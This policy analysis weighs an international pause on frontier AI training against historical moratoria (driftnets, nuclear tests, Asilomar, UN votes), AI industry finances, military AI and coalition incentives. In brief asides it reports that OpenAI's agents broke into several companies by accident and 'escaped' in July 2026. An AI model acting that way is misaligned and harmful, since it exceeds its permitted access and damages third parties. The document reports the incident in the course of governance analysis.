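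Military competition has continued in areas that the resolution leaves out. In October 2026 China fired a projectile from a satellite at a missile launched from the ground, according to Fakti.bg's *China Tests Orbital Weapon to Intercept a Missile*. Two sources told Reuters that the test left no debris field that would endanger other spacecraft (*China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say*, 2026). The resolution is about destroying satellites with missiles launched from the ground, so the test didn't breach it. A cap on pre-training alone would similarly let AI developers keep competing in areas the cap left out.

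### Driftnets and American trade law

Driftnet fishing was an active industry when the UN General Assembly asked fleets to stop. The nets hang like curtains in the open sea, and one could be 48 kilometres long or more, according to *United Nations Resolution 44/225 On Large-Scale Pelagic Driftnet Fishing* (1989). Boats from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan used them to catch squid and tuna, but the nets also killed dolphins, seabirds and turtles. American fishermen complained that the nets took salmon as well.

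The 1989 UN General Assembly resolution recommended a moratorium on large-scale driftnet fishing on the high seas from 30 June 1992, with an exception for regions where good scientific evidence showed that conservation measures could prevent the damage. Members passed it by consensus, and passed a second text the same way in 1990 (UN General Assembly, 1991). They then disagreed about whether to use the exception. One 1991 draft, recorded in the General Assembly committee's report, called for an end to all such fishing by the original date. Another draft asked UN agencies and regional organisations for more study.

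*United Nations General Assembly Resolution 46/215 on Large-Scale Pelagic Drift-Net Fishing* (1991) was a compromise that called for halving such fishing by the end of June 1992 and stopping it completely by the end of December. The Assembly adopted it without a vote, according to United Nations records. Japan had announced a few weeks earlier that it would comply.

Consensus in the General Assembly is weak evidence that the main fishing powers agreed to the moratorium. Two of the three couldn't have voted against it in 1989, because Taiwan was not a UN member and South Korea joined only in September 1991. As non-members, they also had less reason to care what the Assembly recommended. But the United States imported a lot of fish, and its trade law applied to all three.

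The pressure came from US laws. Since 1971 the Pelly Amendment had let the president restrict fish imports from countries that undermined international fishery conservation. A 1987 law extended this threat to driftnet fishing. It required the US government to seek agreements on monitoring driftnet fleets in the North Pacific and gave foreign governments 18 months to sign. If a government didn't sign, the Commerce Department had to certify this, which made sanctions possible. Japan met the deadline in June 1989. South Korea and Taiwan missed it and were certified, but both signed within months, before the US had restricted their exports.

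In 1990 Congress also required countries with driftnet fleets to prove that certain fish they exported to the United States had not been caught with driftnets on the high seas after set dates. President George H. W. Bush lobbied hard for the UN moratorium, according to EBSCO. The Japanese government therefore faced both diplomatic pressure and a risk to its exports when it accepted the moratorium in November 1991.

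The High Seas Driftnet Fisheries Enforcement Act of November 1992 then attached penalties to the UN's deadline:

1. The United States refuses port access to vessels that use large driftnets on the high seas.
2. The Commerce Department names any country whose vessels or nationals do so, and the president opens talks with its government.
3. If the talks don't secure an end to the practice within 90 days, the president must ban imports of fish, fish products and sport-fishing equipment from that country.
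4. If this hasn't worked six months after the country was named, or the country has retaliated, the president may restrict imports of any of its products.

The law was still useful after the main Asian fleets had stopped. When Italian boats kept using large driftnets in the Mediterranean, conservation groups sued the US government, and in 1996 a court ordered the government to name Italy under the law. Italy then agreed to a plan to move its fishermen to other methods. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a later UN resolution welcomed substantial progress since 1992 but noted reports of continuing breaches.

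The trade threat best explains why these fleets stopped, though the resolution also helped. In 1991, a panel under the world trade agreement of the time had objected to an American ban on Mexican tuna caught in ways that killed dolphins. The UN resolution made it easier to present driftnet sanctions as support for an international decision, since every member had let it pass. A resolution on AI could give similar cover to a government that wanted to restrict access to its market. But the government threatening the driftnet sanctions had little driftnet fishing of its own to lose.

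### The nuclear test moratorium

The pause on nuclear tests is the closest of the seven to a pause on frontier training, because rival powers gave up something they thought could decide a war. The Soviet Union announced a halt in March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests. The United States was about to begin its own series and went ahead with it. In August, President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year from 31 October, the opening day of talks on a test-ban treaty, if the Soviet Union also stopped. Britain made a similar offer. The Soviet Union resumed testing before the talks opened, and carried out two more explosions in early November before it joined the pause.

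The governments that paused nuclear testing each made a conditional commitment without signing an agreement, and the conditions became looser over time. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing and promised only to give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first nuclear bomb in February 1960 and three more by the end of April 1961.

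The pause ended on 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb two days after announcing that it would resume testing. The United States resumed underground testing two weeks later. The Soviet Union carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, which it set off three days after the UN General Assembly voted 87–11–1 to ask it not to.

The pause ended mainly because testing had military value. Before it began, the Soviet Union had tested less than half as often as the United States, so a long pause would have helped preserve an American lead. Soviet weapons scientists also had new designs to try. By August 1961 the two powers were in a crisis over Berlin, and the Soviet Union had little goodwill left to protect. It could also cite the tests by France, a US ally, to justify resuming its own.

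A state that trails in AI would have a similar reason to leave a pause, and any country that trained large models outside the agreement could play the role France did. The Soviet Union could hardly have arranged so many tests in two days, so it must have begun preparing while its diplomats were still negotiating. Developers could likewise prepare for a burst of training during an AI pause.

The pause in nuclear testing gave the world almost three years without fallout from new American, Soviet or British explosions. It also kept the Geneva talks going, and in 1963 the three governments agreed on a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except underground ones.

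Later pauses on nuclear testing have lasted much longer. The United States has not carried out a nuclear explosion since 1992. The comprehensive test-ban treaty of 1996 is still not in force because nine states whose ratification is required haven't ratified it (Gungor, 2026, *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban*). Even so, in August 2026 the nuclear powers still had pauses in place, which Guterres asked them to maintain. By the 1990s the oldest nuclear powers had data from hundreds of explosions and could study their weapons with computers, so they had less to gain from another test. But this doesn't fully explain why the pauses lasted, because detection had also improved and the Cold War was over.

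### The biologists' pause

In July 1974 Paul Berg and 10 other American scientists published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in *Science*. Researchers had just learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. The letter asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause tumours, to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The letter asked only for caution with a third kind, which put other animal DNA into bacteria.

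The pause lasted about seven months, and nobody is known to have broken it. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with graded safety rules. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and a few experiments would remain off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a main funder of the research, issued detailed guidelines in 1976.

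Some prominent biologists objected. Joshua Lederberg feared that provisional advice would become rigid law. James Watson had signed the letter but opposed the restrictions by the time of the meeting. Most of their colleagues accepted the rules, partly because the likely alternative was regulation by politicians who knew less about the work.

Scientists agreed to pause these experiments even though they valued them highly. But the pause was easier to accept because the requested delay was only months long and affected competitors equally. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and researchers who ignored the request risked their reputations and grants. Researchers also knew that a meeting would soon decide what came next.

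The 2023 open letter on AI proposed a pause about as long as the one in Berg's letter, also to allow time for safety rules, and in both cases relatively few organisations could do the work. But the AI companies depended on investors and customers who wanted better models, and no public funder could cut off their money. Berg's group also included researchers who were ready to stop their own experiments, whereas in 2023 no leading AI company offered to pause first.

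### Repeated votes on the death penalty

A majority in the UN General Assembly can grow for decades without persuading the main holdouts. In 2007 an Assembly committee voted 99 to 52, with 33 abstentions, to call for a suspension of executions with a view to abolishing the death penalty (UN News, *General Assembly committee backs global moratorium against death penalty*, 2007). The full Assembly adopted the resolution a month later, and members have voted on a new version every two years since 2008.

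| Year | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 104 | 54 | 29 |
| 2012 | 111 | 41 | 34 |
| 2018 | 121 | 35 | 32 |
| 2022 | 125 | 37 | 22 |
| 2024 | 130 | 32 | 22 |
| 2026 (committee only) | 133 | 33 | 16 |

The latest UN vote on a death penalty moratorium, on 13 November 2026, took place in committee. The plenary is due to vote in December, according to Infobae's *México respalda en la ONU la moratoria global* (2026), although some news reports, including Business Standard's *India votes against UNGA resolution seeking moratorium on death penalty* (2026), described the November vote as a decision of the whole Assembly. The comparable vote is therefore the 2024 committee vote, which was 131–36–21 (United Nations' *Texts on Trafficking in Women and Girls, Death Penalty Moratorium*). Support has risen by two votes since then.

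The resolution gained 26 supporters in the plenary from 2007 to 2024, an average of about three from one vote to the next. Its sponsors came from several regions, which made it harder to dismiss as a European project. Brazil introduced the text in 2018, Argentina and Italy led the group behind it in 2024, and Mexico introduced it in 2026.

Much of the new support for the UN's call for a moratorium on the death penalty came from Africa. The International Commission against the Death Penalty's *UN call for moratorium on death penalty gathers strength* lists the Central African Republic, Niger, South Sudan and Tunisia among the new supporters in an earlier committee vote. In 2024, Kenya, Morocco and Zambia voted yes for the first time, as did Antigua and Barbuda in the Caribbean, according to Amnesty International's *UN member states move closer to rejecting death penalty as lawful punishment*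 (2024). Progress was slower in Asia, where Indonesia and Afghanistan had moved from opposition to abstention by the earlier vote and Bangladesh did so in 2024.

These changes suggest that abstention is often a step towards support. Gabon, Kenya, Morocco and Zambia all abstained in 2022 and voted yes two years later. Only Antigua and Barbuda went straight from no to yes. Guinea and Uganda moved the other way in 2024, from support to abstention. Anyone building an AI coalition should probably treat an abstention as a partial success and return to that government before the next vote.

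Opponents weakened the moratorium text without defeating it. Singapore has repeatedly proposed a paragraph reaffirming each country's right to choose its own legal penalties. It passed by 96 votes to 73 with 14 abstentions in 2018, according to a United Nations briefing, and by 105 to 65 with 13 abstentions in 2024. Many governments evidently vote for both the moratorium and a paragraph under which other states may ignore it. A sponsor of an AI pause could expect a similar amendment about each state's right to develop technology.

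Votes for the resolution on a death penalty moratorium may follow changes at home more than they cause them. Zambia abolished the death penalty in 2022 and first supported the resolution in 2024. Mexico had abolished it in 2005, before the votes began. Amnesty International says the resolutions carry moral and political weight, which is plausible, but their effect is hard to separate from a trend towards abolition that was already under way. By the end of 2025, 113 countries had abolished the death penalty for all crimes.

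The remaining executions are concentrated in a few countries. Amnesty counted at least 2,707 in 17 countries in 2025, Infobae reports, up 78% from the year before and the highest figure since 1981. Iran carried out about 80% of the recorded executions. China, which keeps its figures secret, probably executes more people than any other country. Frontier training is similarly concentrated, so a resolution on it could gain dozens of votes without affecting the largest runs. Two years between votes would also be too long, given how fast training compute grows.

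### A cloning text that asked for too much

In 2001, almost every government supported negotiating a treaty against creating cloned babies. The negotiations ended in 2005 with a divided vote on a declaration. Some states, including the United States and Costa Rica, had also wanted to ban therapeutic cloning, in which scientists make cloned embryos to obtain stem cells and do not intend a birth.

The UN General Assembly's *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005) asked states to ban every kind of human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and with protecting human life. Each side could read that wording differently, an ambiguity that Langlois criticises in *The global governance of human cloning* (2017). The ambiguity didn't produce consensus. The vote was 84 in favour and 34 against, with 37 abstentions. Another 36 members didn't vote, so only 44% of the membership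 supported the text.

Britain, China, France, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea were among the countries that voted no. In the United Nations account of the meeting, several said they opposed cloning babies but not necessarily cloning research. Singapore's delegate complained that others had "hijacked" the original initiative. Britain called the result a weak political statement that would not affect its support for stem cell research.

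Research cloning continued. In 2013 a team in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos, although the United States had voted for the declaration. No one has shown that a cloned baby exists, but this is weak evidence that the declaration had an effect, because governments already opposed the idea and the procedure was dangerous. UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, considered a treaty in 2008, but that effort also failed.

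A resolution on AI could fail in the same way if its sponsors combined a pause with requests that nearly everyone accepts, such as reporting serious incidents. The cloning vote therefore supports putting the pause in a separate resolution. Vague wording would be a poor alternative, since a developer and a campaigner could each claim that a phrase like "unsafe training" supported their position.

### Testing the three explanations

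The low value of the paused activity explains the seabed and anti-satellite cases fairly well. This explanation can be circular, because people tend to infer that an activity was worth little from the fact that someone gave it up. In these two cases, though, mining companies' own decisions and the other ways a military can test its missiles provide separate evidence. The nuclear case supports the same explanation from the opposite direction. Low value makes a pause easier to keep, but it isn't necessary. The driftnet fleets gave up a real source of income, and the biologists postponed work that mattered a great deal to them.

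Visible breaches seem to matter mainly when someone is able and willing to respond. Patrols could find driftnet boats at sea, and American law penalized violations. Visibility alone did not stop the Soviet Union, which announced its return to nuclear testing, or Iran, which executed more than 2,000 people in a year despite Amnesty's public counts. The biologists kept their promise even though outsiders rarely entered their laboratories. Visibility probably matters most for reassuring the states that comply, which may otherwise suspect one another of cheating and stop complying.

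The strongest evidence from any single case is for the threat of sanctions, and only in the driftnet case did a powerful state make such a threat. That state had a large market, its fishermen wanted the ban, and the targets of the threat depended on selling to it. Nobody had comparable influence over the Soviet Union in 1961, and nobody has it now over the countries that carry out the most executions. Research funders had similar but weaker influence over the biologists.

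A long pause on large training runs has poor prospects on all three counts. The runs are valuable to companies and governments, and outsiders can see a large data centre far more easily than they can tell what it is computing. The United States enforced the driftnet moratorium, but here it would be the main country that others were asking to stop. However, private companies do the training, and unlike the Soviet Union's weapons laboratories, they have to obey the laws of the foreign countries where they operate and sell.

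A modest training standard is closer to the anti-satellite pledge, since a frontier state could accept it and keep nearly all of its advantage. A pause of a few months, with a date set for deciding what follows, would be closer to what the biologists did. Neither needs the threat of sanctions as much as a long pause does. The driftnet case suggests that a long pause would require other large markets to put pressure on the United States, which was not necessary in 1991.

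## The commercial and military value of frontier AI

The nuclear test pause of 1958 ended mainly because tests were worth too much to the governments that had suspended them. Large AI training runs may be worth even more, to private companies as well as states. Under a pause, AI developers would delay the models they hope to sell next. Cloud companies and their lenders would wait longer for a return on their new data centres, and the American and Chinese governments would hold back a technology that matters to their armed forces.

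### Revenue and valuations

Anthropic's finances are the easiest to examine, because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. Its revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the second, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Revenue for the first nine months was $33.24 billion, about 13 times the figure a year earlier. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second.

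On 19 November Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50, which valued the company at about $2 trillion (The Korea Times, *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*, 2026). They closed at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026), which implies a value of roughly $1.75 trillion, or 26 times annualized third-quarter revenue.

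OpenAI, which is still private, told its backers that its annualised revenue (usually one month's sales multiplied by 12) was close to $50 billion at the end of September. Press reports had put it at about $70 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026). It was still about $50 billion at the end of November, and the company's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections (EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026)). Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) gives OpenAI's valuation as $852 billion, and in the autumn the company was negotiating new funding at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion.

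A pause that left existing models on sale would not take away this revenue, but it would threaten the growth that investors are paying for. Investors disagree widely about how much growth to expect. One research firm, New Constructs, valued Anthropic at $150 billion, less than a tenth of its price on the first day.

The commercial loss from a pause also depends on which other companies pause. A company that pauses alone can lose customers to a rival with a better model. In a joint pause, those customers would have no newer model to switch to, but companies would still have to delay sales to customers whose work today's models can't do.

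### Spending on data centres

The largest sums belong to the companies that build and rent out computing power. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the spending plans of four of them. The Oracle figure comes from *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (International Business Times, 2026) and covers the company's 2027 financial year.

| Company | Planned capital spending |
|---|---|
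| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| Oracle | $90–95 billion |

The first four plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. They spent over $210 billion of that in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Most of the spending is for AI, but much of that goes toward serving customers rather than training.

Together, the five companies no longer generate enough cash to pay for this. In their latest quarter, they spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment than their operations brought in, and only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). They issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Bank of America thinks the biggest data-centre companies could spend as much as $1.16 trillion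 in 2027, about $163 billion more than they would have available (LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026)).

### Why delay is expensive

AI companies owe rent and interest whether or not they are training models. One of Anthropic's equipment leases costs about $125.2 billion over five years, or about $69 million a day, according to International Business Times' *When Is Anthropic's IPO?*. If the equipment stood idle during a six-month pause, Anthropic would still pay about $12.5 billion for it. The loss would be smaller if Anthropic used the equipment to serve customers, as it could with much of it, but the company rented it on the assumption that it would also be training new models.

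Anthropic has spending commitments of $895.4 billion, running as far as 2045. About $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months from the end of September 2026, and nearly half the total is due before the end of 2030 (Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation*). The payments due in those 12 months average $17.5 billion a quarter, slightly more than the company's third-quarter revenue. From late 2027, the payments rise to over $100 billion a year. So unless revenue keeps up, a pause in 2028 would hurt Anthropic more than the same pause in 2027.

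The company could survive a short pause. It had $146.6 billion in cash and other liquid assets before the share sale, which raised about $79 billion more. Its suppliers may be more exposed. Oracle has $664 billion of contracted future revenue, builds data centres for OpenAI and Meta, and plans to raise about $40 billion in debt and equity to pay for construction. When OpenAI's revenue turned out to be lower than reported, shares in Nvidia, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave fell.

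Waiting also costs developers money because the chips they order lose value as better ones appear. Oracle delivered more than 300,000 graphics processors to customers in its latest quarter. A developer that left new chips unused during a six-month pause would lose half a year of their useful life. Market research firm Gartner estimates that over $3.5 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure could be at risk of write-downs by 2030 if AI revenue disappoints, according to The Business Times' *AI spending fears threaten to swamp Big Tech’s strong earnings* (2026).

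Share listings give many more people a stake in continued growth. Anthropic's seven founders owned shares worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, TSMC, Google and Microsoft bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares privately, so companies that sell chips or computing power to AI developers now also own part of one. OpenAI has put off its listing, probably until early 2027. Altman said in September that it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", citing safety concerns.

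Listing has not so far stopped Anthropic from delaying a model. Amodei's September essay apparently did not deter investors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets mega-IPO before US Thanksgiving holiday* (2026). On the day of the listing he promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" and not to give in to business pressure (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Eleven days later he announced a delay of at least six weeks in pre-training. Outside shareholders would also struggle to overrule him, because the founders control 50.1% of the votes through a single special share, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). None of this shows what would happen if a pause lasted a year and revenue stopped growing.

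Some investors might welcome slower building. In Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending, and 52% expected at least one of the big data-centre companies to announce a cut within six months. When Meta raised its future spending commitments by $125 billion to $825 billion in October, its shares fell 6.1% the next day. These investors are worried about returns rather than safety, and they would probably object to leaving finished data centres idle. A coalition might therefore find it easier to get companies to postpone new data centres than to stop using the ones they have.

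### What armed forces want from AI

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It wanted their models for warfighting, intelligence and office systems. The contracts were small by commercial standards, as Anthropic now takes in almost $200 million a day. The military therefore depends on the companies' civilian business far more than the companies depend on the military.

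Public debate concentrates on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human approving each strike. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, the operator of a remotely piloted drone may make every decision, and some autonomous weapons don't use AI. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) describes growing alarm about the use of autonomous weapons in Sudan, Ukraine and the Middle East. Activists say armed drones that can strike independently have been used in a few places but are not yet widespread, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Such reports are often hard to confirm because public information seldom shows how much a human took part in an attack.

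A pause on the largest training runs would have little effect on armed drones. A drone has to recognise a vehicle, which takes a much smaller model than Claude or GPT-6. Frontier models matter more for analysing intelligence, planning, writing software and breaking into computer systems. OpenAI's agents broke into several companies by accident in July, and a government could want to use the same ability deliberately. Militarily, a pause would therefore mostly hold back future intelligence and cyber operations, which are the activities governments disclose least about.

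### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

When Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, the American government refused any restrictions and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

Courts have disagreed about whether the government could designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a designation parallel to the Pentagon's, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith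 Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

Anthropic had asked for much less than a pause. It wanted to rule out two uses of a model that the Pentagon could otherwise use as it liked. A government that treats such a request as a security risk would presumably resist an international agreement that delayed the model altogether or let foreign inspectors watch its training.

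The Pentagon's dispute with its supplier is better evidence against relying on companies to restrain armies than against agreements between states. The Pentagon objected to a private company deciding what the armed forces could do. Governments do accept limits on weapons when they negotiate the limits themselves and their rivals accept them too, as the United States did with SALT II.

### UN votes on military AI

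The Assembly has voted on military AI by large majorities. The table gives votes as for–against–abstaining.

| Subject | Date | Vote | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | November 2023 (committee) | 164–5–8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| Autonomous weapons | December 2024 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| Autonomous weapons | December 2025 | 164–6–7 | Six states, including the US and Russia |
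| Military AI in general | December 2025 | 167–5–5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, US |
| AI in nuclear command | December 2025 | 118–9–44 | Nine states, including the US and Russia |

The totals come from the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, UN accounts of the later plenary meetings, and the record of the General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). None of these resolutions declared a moratorium. In October 2026, 163 states supported another committee resolution on autonomous weapons, which called for negotiations on an instrument.

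These majorities are far bigger than the 79 votes for Russia's draft on civilian AI in November 2026. Military subjects evidently don't deter most governments, and a sponsor with a good text can win well over 100 votes. The problem is that the opponents can include the United States, which supported a resolution on military AI in 2024 and opposed a similar one a year later, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The American delegation said the 2025 text risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance.

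That text's main practical effect was a three-day meeting that governments and campaigners held in Geneva in June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that it was the first UN gathering on military AI in general. If the United States votes against discussing military AI, it is very unlikely to vote for a limit on training.

A state can accept the principle of human control of nuclear weapons and still reject a UN resolution about it. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. India told the Assembly's First Committee the same in October 2026, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Yet the 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command drew more opposition and abstentions than any other in the table. A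 sponsor should therefore not assume that a leader who speaks of human control will support a resolution requiring it.

### The weapons review conference

Most of the detailed work on autonomous weapons takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that covers weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

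Pressure for a new treaty had been growing before the review conference in November 2026. By September, 76 states supported negotiations, 70 of them parties to the Convention (Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026)). A group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument without saying whether it would be binding. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) then proposed that the conference start negotiations. Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year.

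About 100 countries backed regulation of autonomous weapons, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. The conference ended early on 21 November with a mandate for the experts to "elaborate" an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

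Both reactions are reasonable. After more than a decade of talks, the parties have agreed to work on a text. But they have not decided its legal force, the issue they disagreed about most, and no state has to change its conduct in the meantime.

The talks on autonomous weapons are a discouraging precedent for a pause on AI training. Autonomous weapons have a clear definition, more than 160 governments want talks, and armies do not yet depend on them. Frontier training is already a large industry, and there is far less agreement on limiting it. A sponsor that needed consensus among the military powers would probably get a similar mandate for further talks.

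### Exempting or including military training

Exempting military work to avoid all this would work badly for a pause, because one exempt training run can undo it. The American resolution of 2024 made such an exemption, which works well enough for a resolution about development or access to technology.

If every developer except defence ministries stopped training above 10^26 FLOP, a government could pay one of its usual companies to train the next frontier model in the same data centre. The armed forces and intelligence agencies would use the model first. When the pause ended, the company could sell it to everyone else, and its staff would have learned how to train at that scale. Rivals would see a data centre drawing full power but could not tell whether the run was really for defence, so they would have a good reason to declare a military run of their own.

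The exemption would also be unequal. The United States and China have the armed forces and computing power to use it, while a developer in a smaller country with no military customer would have to stop.

Including military runs closes this gap but turns a technology measure into arms control. The United States and Russia, which voted against even a discussion of military AI, would then have to accept limits on it and let others verify that they comply. Their allies might also hesitate. A government that thinks its security depends on American intelligence has little reason to want that intelligence to improve more slowly than China's.

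A text could instead cover every large training run, whoever pays for it, without restricting how anyone uses a finished model. Armed forces could keep all their present systems and put them to any lawful use, so they would give up much less than under a treaty on autonomous weapons. They would still have to disclose secret training runs, or at least let others confirm that there were none. A modest training standard might do better to exclude military runs openly, since sharing test methods for civilian models is useful even if armed forces don't take part.

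### What Washington and Beijing have said

President Trump has rejected slowing AI development in front of both audiences that matter to a coalition, the United Nations and China. On 22 September 2026 he told the General Assembly that the United States rejected outright any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports. Four days later, at the end of a summit with Xi in Washington, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

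CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he gave two reasons. The United States was far ahead of China and meant to stay there, and a leading country had nothing to gain by sharing: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." The two leaders did agree on a channel for AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has gone further and tied AI to national survival. A government with this view will not give up its lead because of public opinion at the UN, though it might if it came to believe that AI itself threatened the country.

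China's position is less clear. Xi has called for humans to keep control of AI, but Chinese state media attacked Amodei's plan for pacing. They had an obvious reason to object, since Amodei wanted democracies to coordinate first and to block chip exports to China. Criticism in state media is not a formal government position, and hostility to an American company's plan doesn't rule out support for one that China helped to write. But China has so far not offered to stop or slow any training run.

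### Can a leader afford to wait?

Accidents may well happen to the leader in AI first, although the case for racing assumes that whoever leads is safer. A country with a six-month lead may only meet the worst failures six months earlier, because its leading company has the most capable agents and uses them internally before anyone else can. The agents that escaped in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, and their victims included other American companies.

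The same is true of weapons. A commander who can't predict what a system will attack may hit the wrong people or start a wider war by mistake. The UN human rights office has warned that autonomous weapons aimed at people could become more accessible to armed groups and criminals, and great powers have as much reason as anyone to prevent that. So even a government that rejects a pause has an interest in better testing and security, which a training standard could provide.

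A state that is ahead can also pause briefly without losing its lead. Trump put the American lead at one to two years. If he is right, the United States could stop for three months by itself and still be at least nine months ahead. Epoch AI estimates the average gap at seven months, which would leave four. The more confident an American official is about the lead, the weaker the argument that any pause would let China win.

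A delay hurts the leader even less if China also stops. But the US government would have to believe that China had really stopped, and it would give up the chance to extend its lead. Officials who think the next generation of models will decide the contest might reasonably consider even three months too long.

### Why the two sides would want different dates

A state that is behind may welcome a pause if it can keep catching up. A fixed compute cap would allow this because it stops the largest developers first. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the developer of Grok 4 could not repeat its largest run. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so its developer could use about 25 times as much compute on a training run before reaching the cap. If its training compute grew fivefold a year, that would take two years. Newer Chinese models probably used more compute than R1, but China would still have more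 room to grow than the United States.

A pacing rule has the opposite effect. Suppose no developer may more than double the size of its largest training run in a year. A developer whose largest run is a fifth the size of its rival's will stay at a fifth as long as both grow at the permitted rate. The leader keeps its position and gets more time for safety work. To the follower, the rule looks like an agreement never to catch up in scale. The follower could still catch up in capability through better methods, which makes the rule easier to accept, but its researchers would have to outdo those of a rival with more computing power.

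The two sides would therefore disagree about when to start a pause as well as what to sign. The leader would prefer to start just after finishing a major training run, when it has a new model to sell and study, while the follower would prefer to start before that run or after it has caught up. In 1958 both superpowers finished a series of nuclear tests before offering to stop. AI developers start large runs at different times and rarely say when, so no date would seem fair to all of them.

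Disagreement about the size of the gap makes this worse. Epoch AI has found gaps of four to 14 months for different models, while Trump speaks of up to two years. If China carried on training, a six-month pause might erase all of a four-month US lead, or a quarter of a two-year one. Chinese officials, who know more about China's unreleased models, may have a different estimate.

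## Choosing whom to recruit and on what conditions

Since the United States and China would want different terms, a coalition builder might start with the roughly 190 other states, most of which would give up very little by signing. Whether their signatures would help depends on why states join and stay in agreements that nobody can enforce. Economists have studied this question mainly for agreements on pollution and fishing.

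### Why coalitions tend to stay small

No court or police force can reliably make a state keep its word, so an agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning each member does better by staying than by leaving. Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* treats problems such as overfishing and climate change as versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Every state gains from shared restraint, but each would rather free ride, leaving the restraint to the others.

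Suppose each of ten identical states could hold back its largest training runs. A state that does so loses 3.5 units but gives all ten states, itself included, a gain of 1. A state acting alone would lose 3.5 and gain only 1, so it keeps training. If several states hold back together, each member's net gain is the number of members minus 3.5, while each outsider gains the number of members without holding back.

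| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – | 9 |

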